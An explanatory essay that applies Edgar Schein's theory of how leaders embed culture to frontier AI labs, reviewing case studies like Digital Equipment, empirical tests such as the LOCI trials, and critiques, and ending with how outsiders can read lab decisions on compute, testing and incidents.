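# How leaders transmit culture at AI labs: Schein's embedding mechanisms applied

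## What did Edgar Schein say leaders do to create a culture?

Edgar Schein (1928–2023) was an American social psychologist who joined the MIT Sloan School of Management in 1956 and stayed for half a century. He did much to establish the study of organizational culture. Jennifer Chatman, a management professor at Berkeley, credits him in an article from MIT Sloan with bringing "discipline and precision" to a concept that did not lend itself to focused study. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (first published in 1985; fourth edition 2010), Schein argued that people learn what matters in an organization mostly from what its leaders do day to day, and much less from what those leaders write down.

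The argument is relevant to AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them promise caution in public while competing hard to build the technology first. Their employees have to work out how much each aim really matters, and Schein described in detail how employees do that.

### Culture as something a group has learned

Schein's 1990 article *Organizational Culture* defines culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group invents, discovers or develops while learning to cope with the problems of surviving in its environment and holding together as a group. The assumptions have worked well enough for members to consider them valid, so members teach them to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel about those problems. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which a company's culture can mean its perks, its slogans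 or the general mood of the office.

People can therefore work together without having a culture in this sense. They need a shared history first, and an organization with constant turnover may never build one. A large organization may also contain several cultures, some in conflict. An earlier working paper, *Organizational Culture* (Schein, 1983), adds that the group must have taken in new members, because it does not test whether its own members agree until it has to decide what to pass on to a recruit. Many AI labs are young and have hired most of their people within a few years, so it is an open question how far any of them has a single culture.

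Schein divided culture into three levels. The first is artifacts, which are whatever a visitor can see, hear or read, such as the office layout, the way people dress and address each other, and the company's products and records. Artifacts are easy to observe but hard to interpret. For instance, when OpenAI releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's risks and the tests that staff ran on it. A reader can't tell from the card alone whether the engineers regard those tests as a real hurdle or as paperwork.

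Espoused values are the values that people in an organization say it has, whether or not anyone acts on them. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, commits the company to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Readers can't tell from the charter alone whether this promise would govern a real decision.

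Underlying assumptions are beliefs that members take so much for granted that they no longer discuss them. Schein thought that these determine both behavior and espoused values. They are the hardest level of culture to illustrate from outside. Anthropic's leaders have often argued in public that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have careful developers at the front than to leave it to others. This is a plausible candidate for an underlying assumption, but it is an espoused value as long as Anthropic's employees argue about it. Schein took it as a sign that a value had become an assumption when insiders refused to discuss it, or thought the person who raised it ignorant or insane.

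### From a founder's belief to a shared assumption

In Schein's account, a company's culture starts as its founder's opinions. *The Role of the Founder in the Creation of Organizational Culture* (Schein, 1983) reports on a dozen or more entrepreneurs whom Schein had watched over several decades. He found them consistently strong-minded about what to do and how to do it. They arrived with theories about the market, human nature, and how to find out what is true.

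The founder then gets the group to try acting on the theory, whether or not members believe it yet. Schein calls this step "embedding" and notes that it guarantees nothing, since the theory may not solve the group's problem.

Whether a founder's assumptions become part of the culture depends on results. If they are wrong, the group fails early and the assumptions disappear with it. If the company does well, members conclude that the founder's way works and repeat it. Eventually they see no reason to argue about it and stop noticing it, and new recruits learn it as simply how things are done there. Schein describes a supermarket founder who believed that only close personal supervision would keep stores spotless and teach managers their job. The chain's growth made him surer of this method, and he kept to it for life.

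A founder's beliefs do not automatically become the company's culture. Another of the entrepreneurs built up financial service firms, handed each to a manager he trusted and stayed out of the way, and their cultures varied with the managers. As any company ages, its members also gain experience of their own, so its later assumptions reflect what the whole group has been through as well as what the founder brought.

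Success doesn't reliably show that a belief is correct, though. A company can prosper because its market is booming, and its members may still credit the founder's habits. The fifth edition of *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (Schein and Schein, 2016), which Schein wrote with his son Peter, gives the organization's success as the main short-run criterion for whether leaders should press their beliefs on it, but points out that this criterion misses the long-range consequences of many beliefs. An AI lab that releases models quickly and gains customers could see its approach confirmed within weeks, while any harm from hurried testing might take years to appear or might fall on people outside the company.

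In 1990 Schein wrote that psychologists only partly understood how a group learns something in common, and that the field was still looking for hypotheses more than testing them. Researchers have since tried to test his hypotheses, with mixed results.

### Why a crisis leaves such a deep mark

Schein distinguished two ways in which groups learn. Sometimes members try different things until one solves their problem, and they keep doing it until they notice that it has stopped working and look for something else. At other times, members find a response that relieves a fear. They will probably keep repeating it, even long after the danger has passed, because the only way to find out whether it has passed is to stop, and nobody is willing to try.

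A crisis produces a lot of defensive learning, because everyone is anxious at once and people remember whatever seemed to bring relief. Schein describes a company that nearly went bankrupt because it over-engineered its products and priced them too high. It survived by selling something cheaper and of lower quality. Some years later the market wanted an expensive, high-quality product again, but the company could not produce one because its people were still too frightened by the memory of the first attempt.

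Culture can also start to form quickly in a small group. In an example from Schein's work with training groups, a member attacks the leader during a meeting. The leader hits back, the others say nothing or murmur approval, and the attacker apologizes. The group now has the beginnings of a norm against attacking the leader. If the pattern recurs, the norm can become a belief and eventually an assumption. A leader who consistently took such attacks calmly would have started a different norm. For this reason, Schein recommended watching an organization closely when somebody disobeys.

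Schein also noted that a crisis is partly a matter of perception, and for his purposes he counted as a crisis whatever founders and leaders treat as one. One lab might treat an AI model's public misbehavior as an emergency while another treats it as an ordinary bug, and employees can draw a lesson from either reaction.

### The twelve mechanisms

Schein listed twelve ways that any leader can convey values, and he ranked them in two groups. He left out charisma, which some leaders use, because few leaders have it and its effects are hard to predict. The six in the first group, which he called the primary embedding mechanisms, are all things that leaders do.

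1. What leaders pay attention to, measure and control. This is the most powerful of the twelve in the 2010 edition. It covers formal targets and also casual questions, provided the questions keep returning to the same subject. Consistency counts for more than intensity. A company president once wanted his senior managers to develop the people under them. He made half of each manager's bonus depend on it and asked every quarter what each of them had done. Schein thought the regular questions did more than the money.
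2. How leaders react to critical incidents and crises. A young executive at IBM made mistakes that cost several million dollars and expected Tom Watson Jr., the head of the company, to fire him. Watson is said to have replied that IBM had just spent a couple of million dollars educating him.
3. How leaders allocate resources. Budgets show which goals leaders take seriously and which risks they will accept. A leader who dislikes debt will turn down plans that rely on borrowing, including some good ones, and may not even notice certain options.
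4. Deliberate role modeling, teaching and coaching. Welcome speeches and training videos belong here, but employees learn more from watching a leader in unstaged moments.
5. How leaders allocate rewards and status. Schein means what really happens, whatever the published policy. General Foods moved successful product managers to a better product after about eighteen months, too soon for anyone to know whether their marketing had worked. The skill that earned the move was selling a plan to senior management.
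6. How leaders recruit, select, promote and "excommunicate". The last word covers firing people and also sidelining them. Leaders tend to favor candidates who resemble the present members, mostly without realizing it, and so the existing culture reproduces itself.

The other six are secondary. In a young organization they reinforce a culture but do not create it.

1. Organizational design and structure: how leaders divide up the work and who answers to whom. Employees can usually interpret a structure in more than one way.
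2. Systems and procedures: the recurring reports, reviews and budget rounds. These can turn a leader's attention into a routine.
3. Rites and rituals, such as annual retreats and award lunches.
4. The design of physical space, facades and buildings. If leaders do not manage it, it may reflect only the architect's assumptions.
5. Stories about important events and people. Leaders cannot fully control these, and the point of a story is often ambiguous.
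6. Formal statements of philosophy, creeds and charters. At best they cover the small part of a culture that leaders find useful to publish. Many AI labs have an equivalent in a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous abilities require which safeguards before work or release continues.

These supports work only if they are consistent with the leaders' conduct. When they aren't, Schein expected employees either to ignore the supports or to fight over them. In a mature company, however, the structures and procedures become the main thing maintaining the culture, and they even limit who can become a leader. A new chief executive therefore has less power to change the culture than the founder had to create it.

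In the 1990 article, Schein listed five primary and five secondary mechanisms. The first edition of the book, from 1985, very probably had the same ten. By 2010 he had added resource allocation to the primary group and rites and rituals to the secondary. In 1983 he ranked role modeling, attention and reactions to critical events together as the most potent, but the later book puts attention alone first. The addition of resource allocation matters a good deal for AI labs, because the division of computing power is among the most contested decisions their leaders make.

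### When leaders send mixed signals

In Schein's view, leaders cannot avoid sending signals and can only choose how much they manage them. Many manage them badly, often because they have contradictory wishes without knowing it. Sam Steinberg, who built a Canadian supermarket chain, demanded high performance but accepted poor performance from family members, and many competent managers from outside the family left. A bank president told subordinates to think for themselves, then laughed at one of them for making silly errors in a presentation to the whole staff. He apologized later, but the others had already concluded that he did not mean what he said about independence.

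If a leader's attention keeps shifting, employees stop following it. One brilliant technical manager would launch an initiative, demand total support, and launch another two weeks later without saying whether the first still stood. Employees two and three levels down began to rely on their own judgment. If a founder is contradictory, employees tend to tolerate it, since owners seem to have a right to be inconsistent, and they work around it. They may add layers of managers as a buffer, or form groups more loyal to each other than to the company. In extreme cases, the board has to find a way to move the founder out.

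One of Schein's cases comes close to the situation of an AI lab. Alpha Power, his pseudonym for a utility that supplies electricity, gas and steam, worked hard at safety. Supervisors opened every job with a talk about its hazards, any employee could stop work over a danger, and the company gave prizes for safe behavior. But its middle managers felt that their own careers depended more on productivity. The supervisors below them wanted to keep people safe, but knew their bosses would reward them for output. This conflict could have arisen even if everyone at Alpha Power was sincere about safety, because the company rewarded safe behavior at the bottom and productivity in the middle.

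### Digital Equipment under Ken Olsen

Schein's most detailed example is Digital Equipment Corporation, a maker of minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes. Ken Olsen, an engineer, co-founded it in Massachusetts in 1957 and ran it until 1992. Schein consulted for the company and knew its executives well.

In the early years, a newly hired chief financial officer showed the executive committee figures on a product line in trouble. Sales were falling, inventory was too high and manufacturing costs were rising fast. The vice president in charge had not seen the figures and had no answers. Olsen blew up at the vice president, though several people in the room had expected him to turn on the finance chief for grandstanding. He said anyone running the business properly would have known everything the finance chief knew. Schein thought the outburst showed, far more clearly than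 any amount of talk about accountability could have, that Olsen would excuse poor results but not a manager who had lost track of the business.

At another meeting, it came out that each product line had slightly exaggerated its orders to manufacturing to protect itself, and that together they had produced a huge surplus. Olsen said he had rarely been so angry, because the managers had lied, and that anyone who did it again would be fired immediately. When somebody suggested that manufacturing could correct for the exaggeration, he rejected the idea at once because it would have compounded the lie.

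Olsen's silence also showed employees what he valued. Digital's design departments were often overstaffed, with very high budgets and loose cost control, but he rarely commented on it. Employees correctly inferred that he cared far more about a product being good than being cheap.

Olsen conveyed the same values through Schein's other mechanisms. When business was good, he had outbursts about complacency. When it was bad, he became calm and fatherly, punished nobody, and told people not to worry about layoffs because the company would slow its hiring instead. He tolerated and even encouraged subordinates who argued with him or disobeyed him. He hired clever, articulate, tough people, and those who could not hold their own in a debate became isolated and were eventually edged out through what Schein calls benign neglect. The company funded projects that engineers had thought up and argued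 for themselves, and Olsen resisted letting senior managers set targets from above. He drove a small car, dressed informally, and spent hours walking around talking to employees at every level.

The secondary mechanisms were consistent with this. Digital's first home was an old woolen mill, which suited Olsen's frugality, and he set up many kinds of committees because he believed that people reach the truth through debate. Executives discussed long-range strategy at informal off-site "Woods meetings", which often included a hike. Stories were less reliable. According to Schein, when Olsen asked who would ever want a computer at home, he meant computers that would control everything in the house, and he welcomed home computers for work and play. People liked to repeat the remark as proof that he had missed the personal computer.

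The 1990 article describes a company under the pseudonym "Action Company" that is almost certainly Digital. Schein found four connected assumptions there: good ideas come from individuals; people discover the truth by fighting over ideas until one survives; each person must do the right thing, even if that means disobeying the boss; and the company is a family whose members will look after each other. The last assumption made the others bearable, because people could fight hard in meetings when they did not fear losing their place.

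Schein attributes Digital's failure as a business partly to the same habits. By the late 1980s it had more good projects than it could pay for and no accepted way of choosing among them. It tried to fund them all, and several key ones ran late. Compaq bought the company in 1998. Olsen also sent a mixed signal, because he wanted both to give people power and to keep fatherly control. Engineering managers began agreeing with him in meetings, then telling Schein in the hall afterwards that "Ken no longer is on top of the market" and that they would do something different.

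The case is vivid but limited as evidence, because Schein alone chose the incidents to illustrate a theory he already held. He wrote openly that he relied on careful observation, face validity, and whether other people entering the same situation would see what he saw.

### The AI labs and what they compete over

A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in San Francisco in 2015. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Google formed Google DeepMind in 2023 by merging its research group Google Brain with DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014. Meta, which owns Facebook, has built its own models for years. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it is now part of SpaceX. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge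 fund; the start-up Moonshot AI; and the Qwen team at the retail and cloud company Alibaba.

Founders have led most of the independent labs for most of their existence, and Schein believed that what leaders do matters most while founders are in charge. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI teams and the Qwen team, by contrast, belong to older and much larger companies with established procedures, and their heads report to executives who also run other businesses.

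The labs do two broad kinds of technical work. Capabilities work aims to make models able to do more, such as write longer programs or solve harder math problems. Safety work is research, testing and safeguards meant to keep models from causing harm or acting against their developers' intentions. A safety team might check whether a model would help someone build a weapon, or study a model's internal workings for signs of deception. The two kinds of work overlap, so a lab can often count the same project as either. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully can make it both safer and more useful.

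The two compete first for compute, the processing power a lab needs to train, test and run its models. Compute comes from specialized chips, which are expensive and scarce even for the richest labs. A chip running a safety experiment can't also help train the next model or serve paying customers. People are scarce too, because many of the researchers who could find a model's flaws could also make it more capable, and every lab wants them for both jobs. The two also compete for time, since thorough testing takes weeks, and a lab that delays a finished model for another month of tests gives its rivals that month to release theirs.

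## What evidence is there that leaders shape culture in this way?

Schein based his theory on companies that had hired him as a consultant. Other researchers have since tested parts of it with questionnaires, company histories and randomized trials. Their results support the claim that leaders' conduct changes what employees do, but there is much weaker support for the larger claim that it creates lasting shared assumptions.

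### What a consultant's cases can show

Schein studied companies while working as their consultant, a method he called clinical research. A company that wants help will tell a consultant things it would hide from an academic, and will let him watch the senior managers who make policy. In his 1990 article, Schein argued that the origins of a culture are sometimes visible only among those managers.

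Cases of this kind are useful for explaining puzzling behavior. At a European chemical firm that Schein called the Multi Company, an outside consultant would leave memos in one department for its staff to pass on to others, but the memos almost never arrived. Schein traced this to an assumption that a job is its holder's private territory, so giving colleagues information they hadn't asked for was an intrusion and a threat to their self-esteem. A questionnaire would probably not have asked about this assumption.

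Case studies are much weaker evidence of causation. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, describes one in its review *Enhancing Organizational Performance* (1997). In 1979, a Lockheed aircraft plant was behind schedule and over budget, and its workers were too frightened to report problems. Dan Daniels, the new vice president in charge, sent all employees a memo about his management philosophy. He expected them to learn more from his actions, so he walked around the plant talking to people and helping them solve problems. He fired a manager who would not stop treating people harshly and replaced another who would not give accurate information. He also gave the managers blue flight jackets. Two years later, the plant was on schedule and under budget, and morale was much better.

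Schein's list covers nearly everything Daniels did, but we can't tell from the case which of his actions mattered, or whether any did. He took them all at about the same time, and there was no similar plant without him for comparison. A plant in such a bad state might also have improved under almost any new manager. The Council conceded that nobody knew for certain how the plant's culture had affected its performance. Management books also favor successful cases, and would be unlikely to include a vice president who walked around a plant for two years without changing anything.

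The Council also found that theoretical debates about organizational culture far outnumbered empirical studies, and that the studies together had established little. One reason was a dispute over measurement. Schein doubted that a survey could measure culture, because whoever writes the questions has already decided what the culture is about. Defenders of surveys replied that an observer can get to know only a few companies well, too few for most comparisons. The main tests of Schein's ideas rely heavily on surveys and interviews, so by his own standard they may reach only the surface of a culture.

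### Do employees resemble their leaders?

If leaders embed their values in a company, its employees should come to share them. Giberson tested this in 32 companies in the American Midwest in *Embedding Leader Traits*, and later published the study with Christian Resick and Marcus Dickson. The top executive of each company and a total of 467 employees filled in the same questionnaires on five personality traits and ten values, such as security, status and benevolence. The median company had 27 employees, and 18 of the 32 leaders had founded their companies.

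For each company, Giberson correlated the leader's scores on all fifteen characteristics with the employees' average scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two profiles had the same shape, and 0 that they were unrelated. The average correlation across the 32 companies was 0.48. Individual correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.87, and 29 were positive.

Part of this resemblance may also exist between strangers, whose profiles often correlate because most people rate themselves higher on conscientiousness than on, say, a desire for power. Comparing each leader with another company's employees would have shown how much of the 0.48 this explains, but the paper does not report such a comparison. The resemblance was less consistent when Giberson examined each characteristic separately. Agreeable leaders had more agreeable employees (a correlation of 0.34), but the other four personality traits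 showed no reliable link. Four of the ten values showed a link, two of them only by a lenient statistical standard.

Giberson also checked whether leaders' characteristics predicted how their companies were organized, such as the use of teams or incentive pay and the number of management levels. Nine of 165 correlations were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about eight. This is discouraging for the idea that leaders express their values through structures and procedures. Giberson suggested that industry norms, unions and customers may determine much of a company's structure regardless of who runs it, or that his survey covered the wrong features.

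Finally, each participant described the company's culture by dividing 100 points among sketches of four kinds of organization. Giberson had predicted which values in leaders would go with each kind, but the prediction held for only one of the four: leaders who cared about status tended to run competitive, goal-driven companies. A wider search of the data found more links, such as agreeable leaders tending to have close-knit, supportive companies. Because that search tried many combinations, the links it found need to be confirmed in a new sample.

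The sample was also favorable to the theory. Leaders volunteered, many after hearing of the project through Giberson's consulting work or his talks to business groups, and then invited employees whose hiring they had influenced. That was a sensible way to study whether leaders choose people like themselves, but it shows little about employees someone else hired.

### Training leaders to use the mechanisms

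Randomized trials can separate cause from coincidence, and Leadership and Organizational Change for Implementation (LOCI), a program for health-service managers, has made such trials possible. Therapists often attend a course on a new method and then keep working as before. LOCI is meant to prevent this by training the managers who supervise them.

*Testing the leadership and organizational change for implementation (LOCI) intervention* (Aarons, Ehrhart and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program works. Managers attend a two-day course and later refresher days. For a year they have a short weekly coaching call, and they see regular reports on how their staff rate them. They also meet their executives to plan changes that would make the new method part of normal work, such as rewarding therapists who use it or hiring people who already know it. Schein's mechanisms guide these meetings,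 and a one-page supplement called *Embedding Mechanisms* lists all twelve. The program ends with a graduation, which its designers included as a ritual.

*Improving measurement-based care implementation in youth mental health through organizational leadership* (Williams, Ehrhart and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial in 21 clinics for young people in Idaho, Oregon and Nevada. The clinics were adopting a system in which the patient or a parent answers a few questions about symptoms at each session and the therapist reads the results within a week. Every clinic received training in the system. The researchers also randomly assigned 11 clinics to LOCI and offered the leaders of the other 10 web seminars on leadership. They surveyed 252 therapists, who did not know which group their clinic was in.

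Within four months, therapists in the LOCI clinics rated their managers much higher on leading the change, which included anticipating problems, knowing the system, supporting staff and persisting when things went badly. These ratings improved by 1.17 standard deviations more than in the other clinics, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. The clinics' "implementation climate", meaning how far staff felt that their clinic expected, supported and rewarded use of the system, also improved more, by 0.98 standard deviations. Both effects were still substantial six months after the program ended. Ratings of how inspiring managers were in general rose only slightly at first, and the difference then faded, which fits Schein's decision to leave charisma off his list.

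The researchers then asked whether the change in managers explained the change in therapists. By their estimate, better leadership in the first four months accounted for 82% of LOCI's effect on the climate after a year. The better climate in turn accounted for 71% of LOCI's effect on how consistently therapists used the system, and raised the share of sessions for which they had read the results by 14 percentage points. These estimates are rough because there were so few clinics, and the 71% could be anything from 2% to 100%. The researchers assigned clinics to LOCI at random but could not assign them a climate, so some other improvement that came with LOCI might have caused part of the effect they attributed to climate.

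The effect on behavior was real but mostly faded. Williams, Aarons and colleagues (2026) followed the clinics for almost three years in *Effects of a leadership-focused implementation strategy on uptake of digital measurement-based care*, using the system's own logs, which don't depend on anyone's opinion. Each month, they counted the patients whose therapist had looked at the results. When the program ended, the average LOCI clinic had about eight more such patients a month than the average clinic without the program. Nearly two years later, the difference was 1.4.

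Williams and colleagues offer two explanations. Managers may have needed ongoing coaching, or clinics may have found that the system did not fit the way insurers and the government paid them. The first explanation has a precedent in the 1940s and 1950s, when, as Schein recalled, foremen who had changed a good deal during leadership courses went back to their old attitudes once they returned to work. But therapists were still rating their managers highly six months after the coaching stopped, which counts against it. Whatever the cause, using the system had probably not become an underlying assumption in most of the clinics, or it would have been harder to give up.

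A Norwegian trial found smaller effects. *A stepped-wedge randomized trial* (Skar, Braathu and colleagues, 2022) studied 43 clinics that were introducing screening and treatment for post-traumatic stress. All of them received LOCI in three waves, in random order, so clinics still waiting served as a comparison. The 790 therapists' ratings of their managers had been falling before the program began, then rose by 0.42 standard deviations for leadership of the change and by about 0.2 for climate. The trial did not measure whether therapists used the treatments. *Change Doesn’t Happen by Itself* reports interviews held afterwards, in which eleven of the managers described taking more responsibility for the change and becoming more aware of their own leadership.

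Outsiders have done little to check these results. LOCI's developers ran the program themselves in the American trial, according to *Implementation leadership and implementation climate in context*. The plan for the Norwegian trial, *Testing the leadership and organizational change for implementation (LOCI) intervention in Norwegian mental health clinics*, called for tests by people other than the developers. A Norwegian team delivered the program there, but the developers had trained that team.

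The trials also measured therapists' impressions of what their clinic seemed to want, a kind of climate that Schein considered "only a surface manifestation of culture". Because LOCI combines courses, coaching, feedback and planning, a good result can't show which of them worked, let alone which of Schein's twelve mechanisms did.

### Founders' first decisions

James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton looked for founders' lasting effects on their companies through the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which began in the mid-1990s and followed nearly 200 young technology firms in Silicon Valley. They asked founders about their original ideas on what would make employees stay, how to choose them, and how to keep their work on course. Most answers came close to one of five "blueprints".

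In a "commitment" company, the founder wanted employees to feel they belonged, hired people who would fit in, and relied on colleagues to hold each other to standards. A "star" company hired the most talented people it could find, gave them interesting problems and left them largely alone. An "engineering" company also attracted people with interesting work, but chose them for specific skills and relied on the team to keep them in line. A "bureaucracy" used formal procedures to keep people in line. In an "autocracy", people worked for the money and the boss told them what to do.

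These first ideas had effects years later. In *Building the Iron Cage* (1999), Baron, Hannan and Burton found that companies with a bureaucratic blueprint later employed more managers and administrators for their size than companies with a commitment blueprint. In *Labor Pains* (2001), they found that more employees left when leaders changed the blueprint, especially those who had been there longest, and that the company's performance then suffered. The departures suggest that long-serving employees had come to care about the original way of working.

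The project followed companies over time, which Giberson's survey did not. But founders weren't assigned blueprints at random, and presumably picked ones that suited their business. Trouble at a company might also cause it both to change its blueprint and to lose employees. Founders also described their early thinking from memory, sometimes years later.

### Do leaders change people or only choose them?

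Employees could resemble their leader without having learned anything from him. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that people apply to organizations that suit them, leaders pick applicants like themselves, and those who don't fit eventually leave. If most people who worry about AI risk apply to one lab and most who don't worry about it apply to another, the two labs will have different cultures even if their leaders never change anyone's mind.

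Giberson's results fit this explanation at least as well as they fit Schein's. Adult personality is fairly stable, so agreeable leaders probably have agreeable employees because of who joined and who stayed. Values are easier to change. The companies in the study differed on all ten values but on only three of the five personality traits, and Giberson took this as a sign that employees also pick up values at work.

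The American LOCI trial provides stronger evidence. The researchers changed how managers behaved, and therapists reported a different climate four months later. Few clinics could have replaced most of their staff in that time, and random assignment makes it unlikely that one group of clinics started with more suitable people.

Schein could also accept much of the objection, since hiring, promotion and dismissal are among his own mechanisms. Whether leaders change culture by teaching or by selection still matters in practice. A leader who can teach people can change a culture with his existing staff, but if culture changes mainly through selection, he has to change who works there. Giberson speculated that some organizations may therefore be unable to change without a new leader.

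### Does the culture make the leader?

A company may promote people who already share its assumptions, and a manager who has spent twenty years there will have absorbed them. Most of the leaders in Giberson's study had been with their companies for eleven years or more, so a survey taken on one occasion can't show whether they shaped the culture or it shaped them. The National Research Council similarly noted that good results can shape a culture as easily as the reverse, and that only studies that follow organizations for a long time can separate the two effects.

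Some changes to a culture have little to do with anyone inside the organization. Schein describes an aerospace company that was proud of trusting its employees and had no time clocks. After the government discovered that other contractors had been overcharging it, new legislation forced the company to install clocks and other controls, which damaged trust built over thirty years.

The best answer to this objection is that a new company has no culture that could have shaped its founders, though their industry and earlier employers may have done so. The LOCI trials also help, since managers' conduct changed first and the climate followed. Schein largely agreed with the objection for mature companies, because he thought their established structures limit who can become a leader. The objection therefore has more force at Meta or Alibaba than at a lab whose founder is still in charge.

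### One company with several cultures

Joanne Martin, an organizational psychologist at Stanford, thought that researchers tended to find a single company culture because they were looking for one. In *Cultures in Organizations* (1992), she set out three ways to study the same company. In an "integration" study, researchers look for what everybody shares. In a "differentiation" study, they look for groups that agree internally but not with each other. In a "fragmentation" study, they expect confusion, with people agreeing on one issue and splitting in a new way on the next. Martin thought any company would show all three patterns if someone looked for them, and that researchers like Schein mostly looked for the first.

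In an earlier article with Caren Siehl, Martin described how John DeLorean ran a division of General Motors. Head office valued deference and fitting in. DeLorean made fun of both and tried to judge people on their results. He used much the same methods as Schein's founders, but to oppose his superiors' values.

Schein did not dispute this, and in 1990 he wrote that the culture of a large organization is increasingly negotiated among its groups. But his definition counts only shared assumptions as culture, so any disagreement can be treated as outside the culture, which makes his theory harder to disprove.

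Martin's criticism limits what the trials can show about large companies. The American clinics had an average of 12 participating therapists, and the managers whose conduct changed were their immediate supervisors. The results are good evidence that a team leader can influence a team, but much weaker evidence that a chief executive can influence several thousand people, most of whom rarely meet him. At an AI lab, the heads of a safety team and a product team could create strong cultures that have little in common.

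### Complying without believing

Gideon Kunda, an ethnographer, spent about a year in the 1980s inside an American technology company that he called "Tech". Many readers have taken it to be Digital Equipment, the company Schein knew best. Kunda's book *Engineering Culture* (1992) describes managers who talked about the culture constantly and taught it in courses, speeches and company literature. Engineers knew this language well and could use it when they needed to. Many of them also joked about it and took care to keep some distance from the enthusiastic employee they played in meetings.

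Hugh Willmott, a British management scholar, took the criticism further in a 1993 article, *Strength Is Ignorance; Slavery Is Freedom*. He argued that companies that try to manage culture are trying to control what employees think and feel, while telling them that this makes them more independent. He doubted that this control always works, since employees may calculate that they benefit from appearing to agree, and do just enough to keep up the appearance.

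If this is right, an outsider could easily mistake good acting for culture. Schein's theory allows for this. In the 1990 article he distinguished newcomers who accept everything the organization teaches them, those who accept its central assumptions and ignore the rest, and those who reject all of it. He thought the last group would try to undermine the organization if they couldn't leave. But his evidence on Digital came largely from its executives, who had more reason to believe in the company than most employees below them.

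Compliance can sometimes be enough. A therapist who reads a patient's results only because her manager will ask about them has still read them. But she may stop reading them once the manager stops asking, which may partly explain the decline in the American clinics. Similarly, an engineer at an AI lab who runs safety tests only because someone checks might cut them short when everyone is rushing to release a model.

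### A list that fits any story

With twelve mechanisms to choose from, an analyst can explain almost anything after it has happened. When Daniels fired the harsh manager and his plant improved, it was natural to conclude that the dismissal had made other people less afraid. If the plant had got worse, an analyst could have said that the same dismissal had frightened everyone. The list also ranks the mechanisms only roughly, so when two signals conflict, the analyst can decide afterwards which one employees must have noticed.

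Some of Schein's claims could be proved wrong, though, such as that employees follow their leaders' conduct over written values, or that a president's regular questions have more effect than a large bonus. Anyone can test such claims by writing down a prediction before seeing the result. Aarons and colleagues designed a form on which each team records every step it takes to promote a new method, how often it takes that step and how much it emphasizes it. This record would make it harder to pick a convenient explanation later. Some predictions in this field have already failed, such as Giberson's prediction that leaders' values would show in their companies' structures and the LOCI researchers' prediction that a more inspiring manager would produce a better climate.

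### Which mechanisms have direct tests

None of these studies changed one mechanism while holding the other eleven constant, so they can't isolate the effect of any single mechanism. The LOCI trials came closest, testing something like leaders' attention combined with teaching and coaching. They changed how closely managers followed a new method and how much they helped staff with it, and staff responded. It is encouraging that the best evidence concerns something close to attention, because Schein ranked attention first.

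Giberson's survey and the Stanford project give moderate support to hiring as a way leaders shape culture, though neither can show how much people learn after they arrive. Rewards were part of LOCI, but the trials can't separate their effect from that of the rest of the program. The evidence on structures and procedures is mixed. The Stanford researchers found traces of founders' ideas in how companies were organized, while Giberson found almost none.

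The other mechanisms include how leaders react in a crisis, how they divide resources and whom they dismiss, along with rituals, buildings, stories and formal statements. The evidence for them is mostly anecdotes like those about IBM and Digital. This makes it harder to apply the theory to AI labs, because outsiders are most likely to hear about events that involve these mechanisms, such as a botched release, a dispute over computing power or the firing of a critic.

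## How can an outsider read these signals in an AI lab?

Schein could sit in on executive meetings at Digital Equipment, but people outside an AI lab have to rely on product launches, company reports, court filings and what employees tell journalists. Each of Schein's six primary mechanisms still corresponds to decisions that a lab makes regularly, and outsiders can see at least part of most of these decisions.

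| Primary mechanism | Lab decisions to look for | Best source | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaders pay attention to, measure and control | Which figures come up at every company meeting; whether a failed safety test gets the same follow-up as a missed deadline | Internal documents in court filings; employees from several teams | Mostly staff |
| Reactions to critical incidents | Withdrawing a model, pausing training, publishing an explanation, blaming someone | The company's incident report, read beside accounts from critics and the people affected | Both, though only staff see most of the blame |
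| Allocation of resources | Safety teams' share of compute and staff; weeks of testing before a launch | Budgets and headcounts, where a company or a court discloses them | Mostly staff; the public gets estimates |
| Role modeling, teaching and coaching | Whether leaders follow their own security and testing rules, admit mistakes and change their minds | Several employees' accounts of the same event; recordings of talks | Both, but only staff see the unstaged moments |
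| Rewards and status | Which work earns promotions and bonuses; who joins the executive meetings | Promotion criteria and pay plans; employees' testimony | Mostly staff; the public sees senior titles |
| Recruitment, promotion and dismissal | Senior hires, firings and resignations; what departing staff must sign | Contracts and tribunal records that include both sides | Both, though the reasons are often in dispute |

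What leaders pay attention to comes first in Schein's ranking of embedding mechanisms, and it is one of the hardest to see from outside. Court filings help because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would not otherwise publish, but the lawyers on each side quote the passages that suit them. Employees from different teams are the next best source. If a safety researcher and a product manager want different things from a meeting but describe it in the same way, they are probably describing it accurately.

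### What makes a decision informative

A decision reveals most about leaders' priorities when they have to give something up to make it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of AI companies by a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, each would do so only if well-funded rivals in several countries also stopped, under terms that everyone could verify. Both companies may be sincere, but leaders who cared only about winning could endorse the same thing, since they would lose nothing unless all their rivals agreed.

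For a decision to show what leaders want, they must also have been free to choose otherwise. OpenAI at first gave its model GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", but the US government had asked for the restriction, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*, so it may not reflect caution by OpenAI's leaders. Pressure can also come from the press. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that OpenAI was the only company it covered that had published its full whistleblowing policy, the rules for employees who report wrongdoing. OpenAI did so only after journalists had revealed highly restrictive clauses against criticizing the company. The policy may protect employees just as well as one published without that pressure, but it is weaker evidence of what the leaders wanted.

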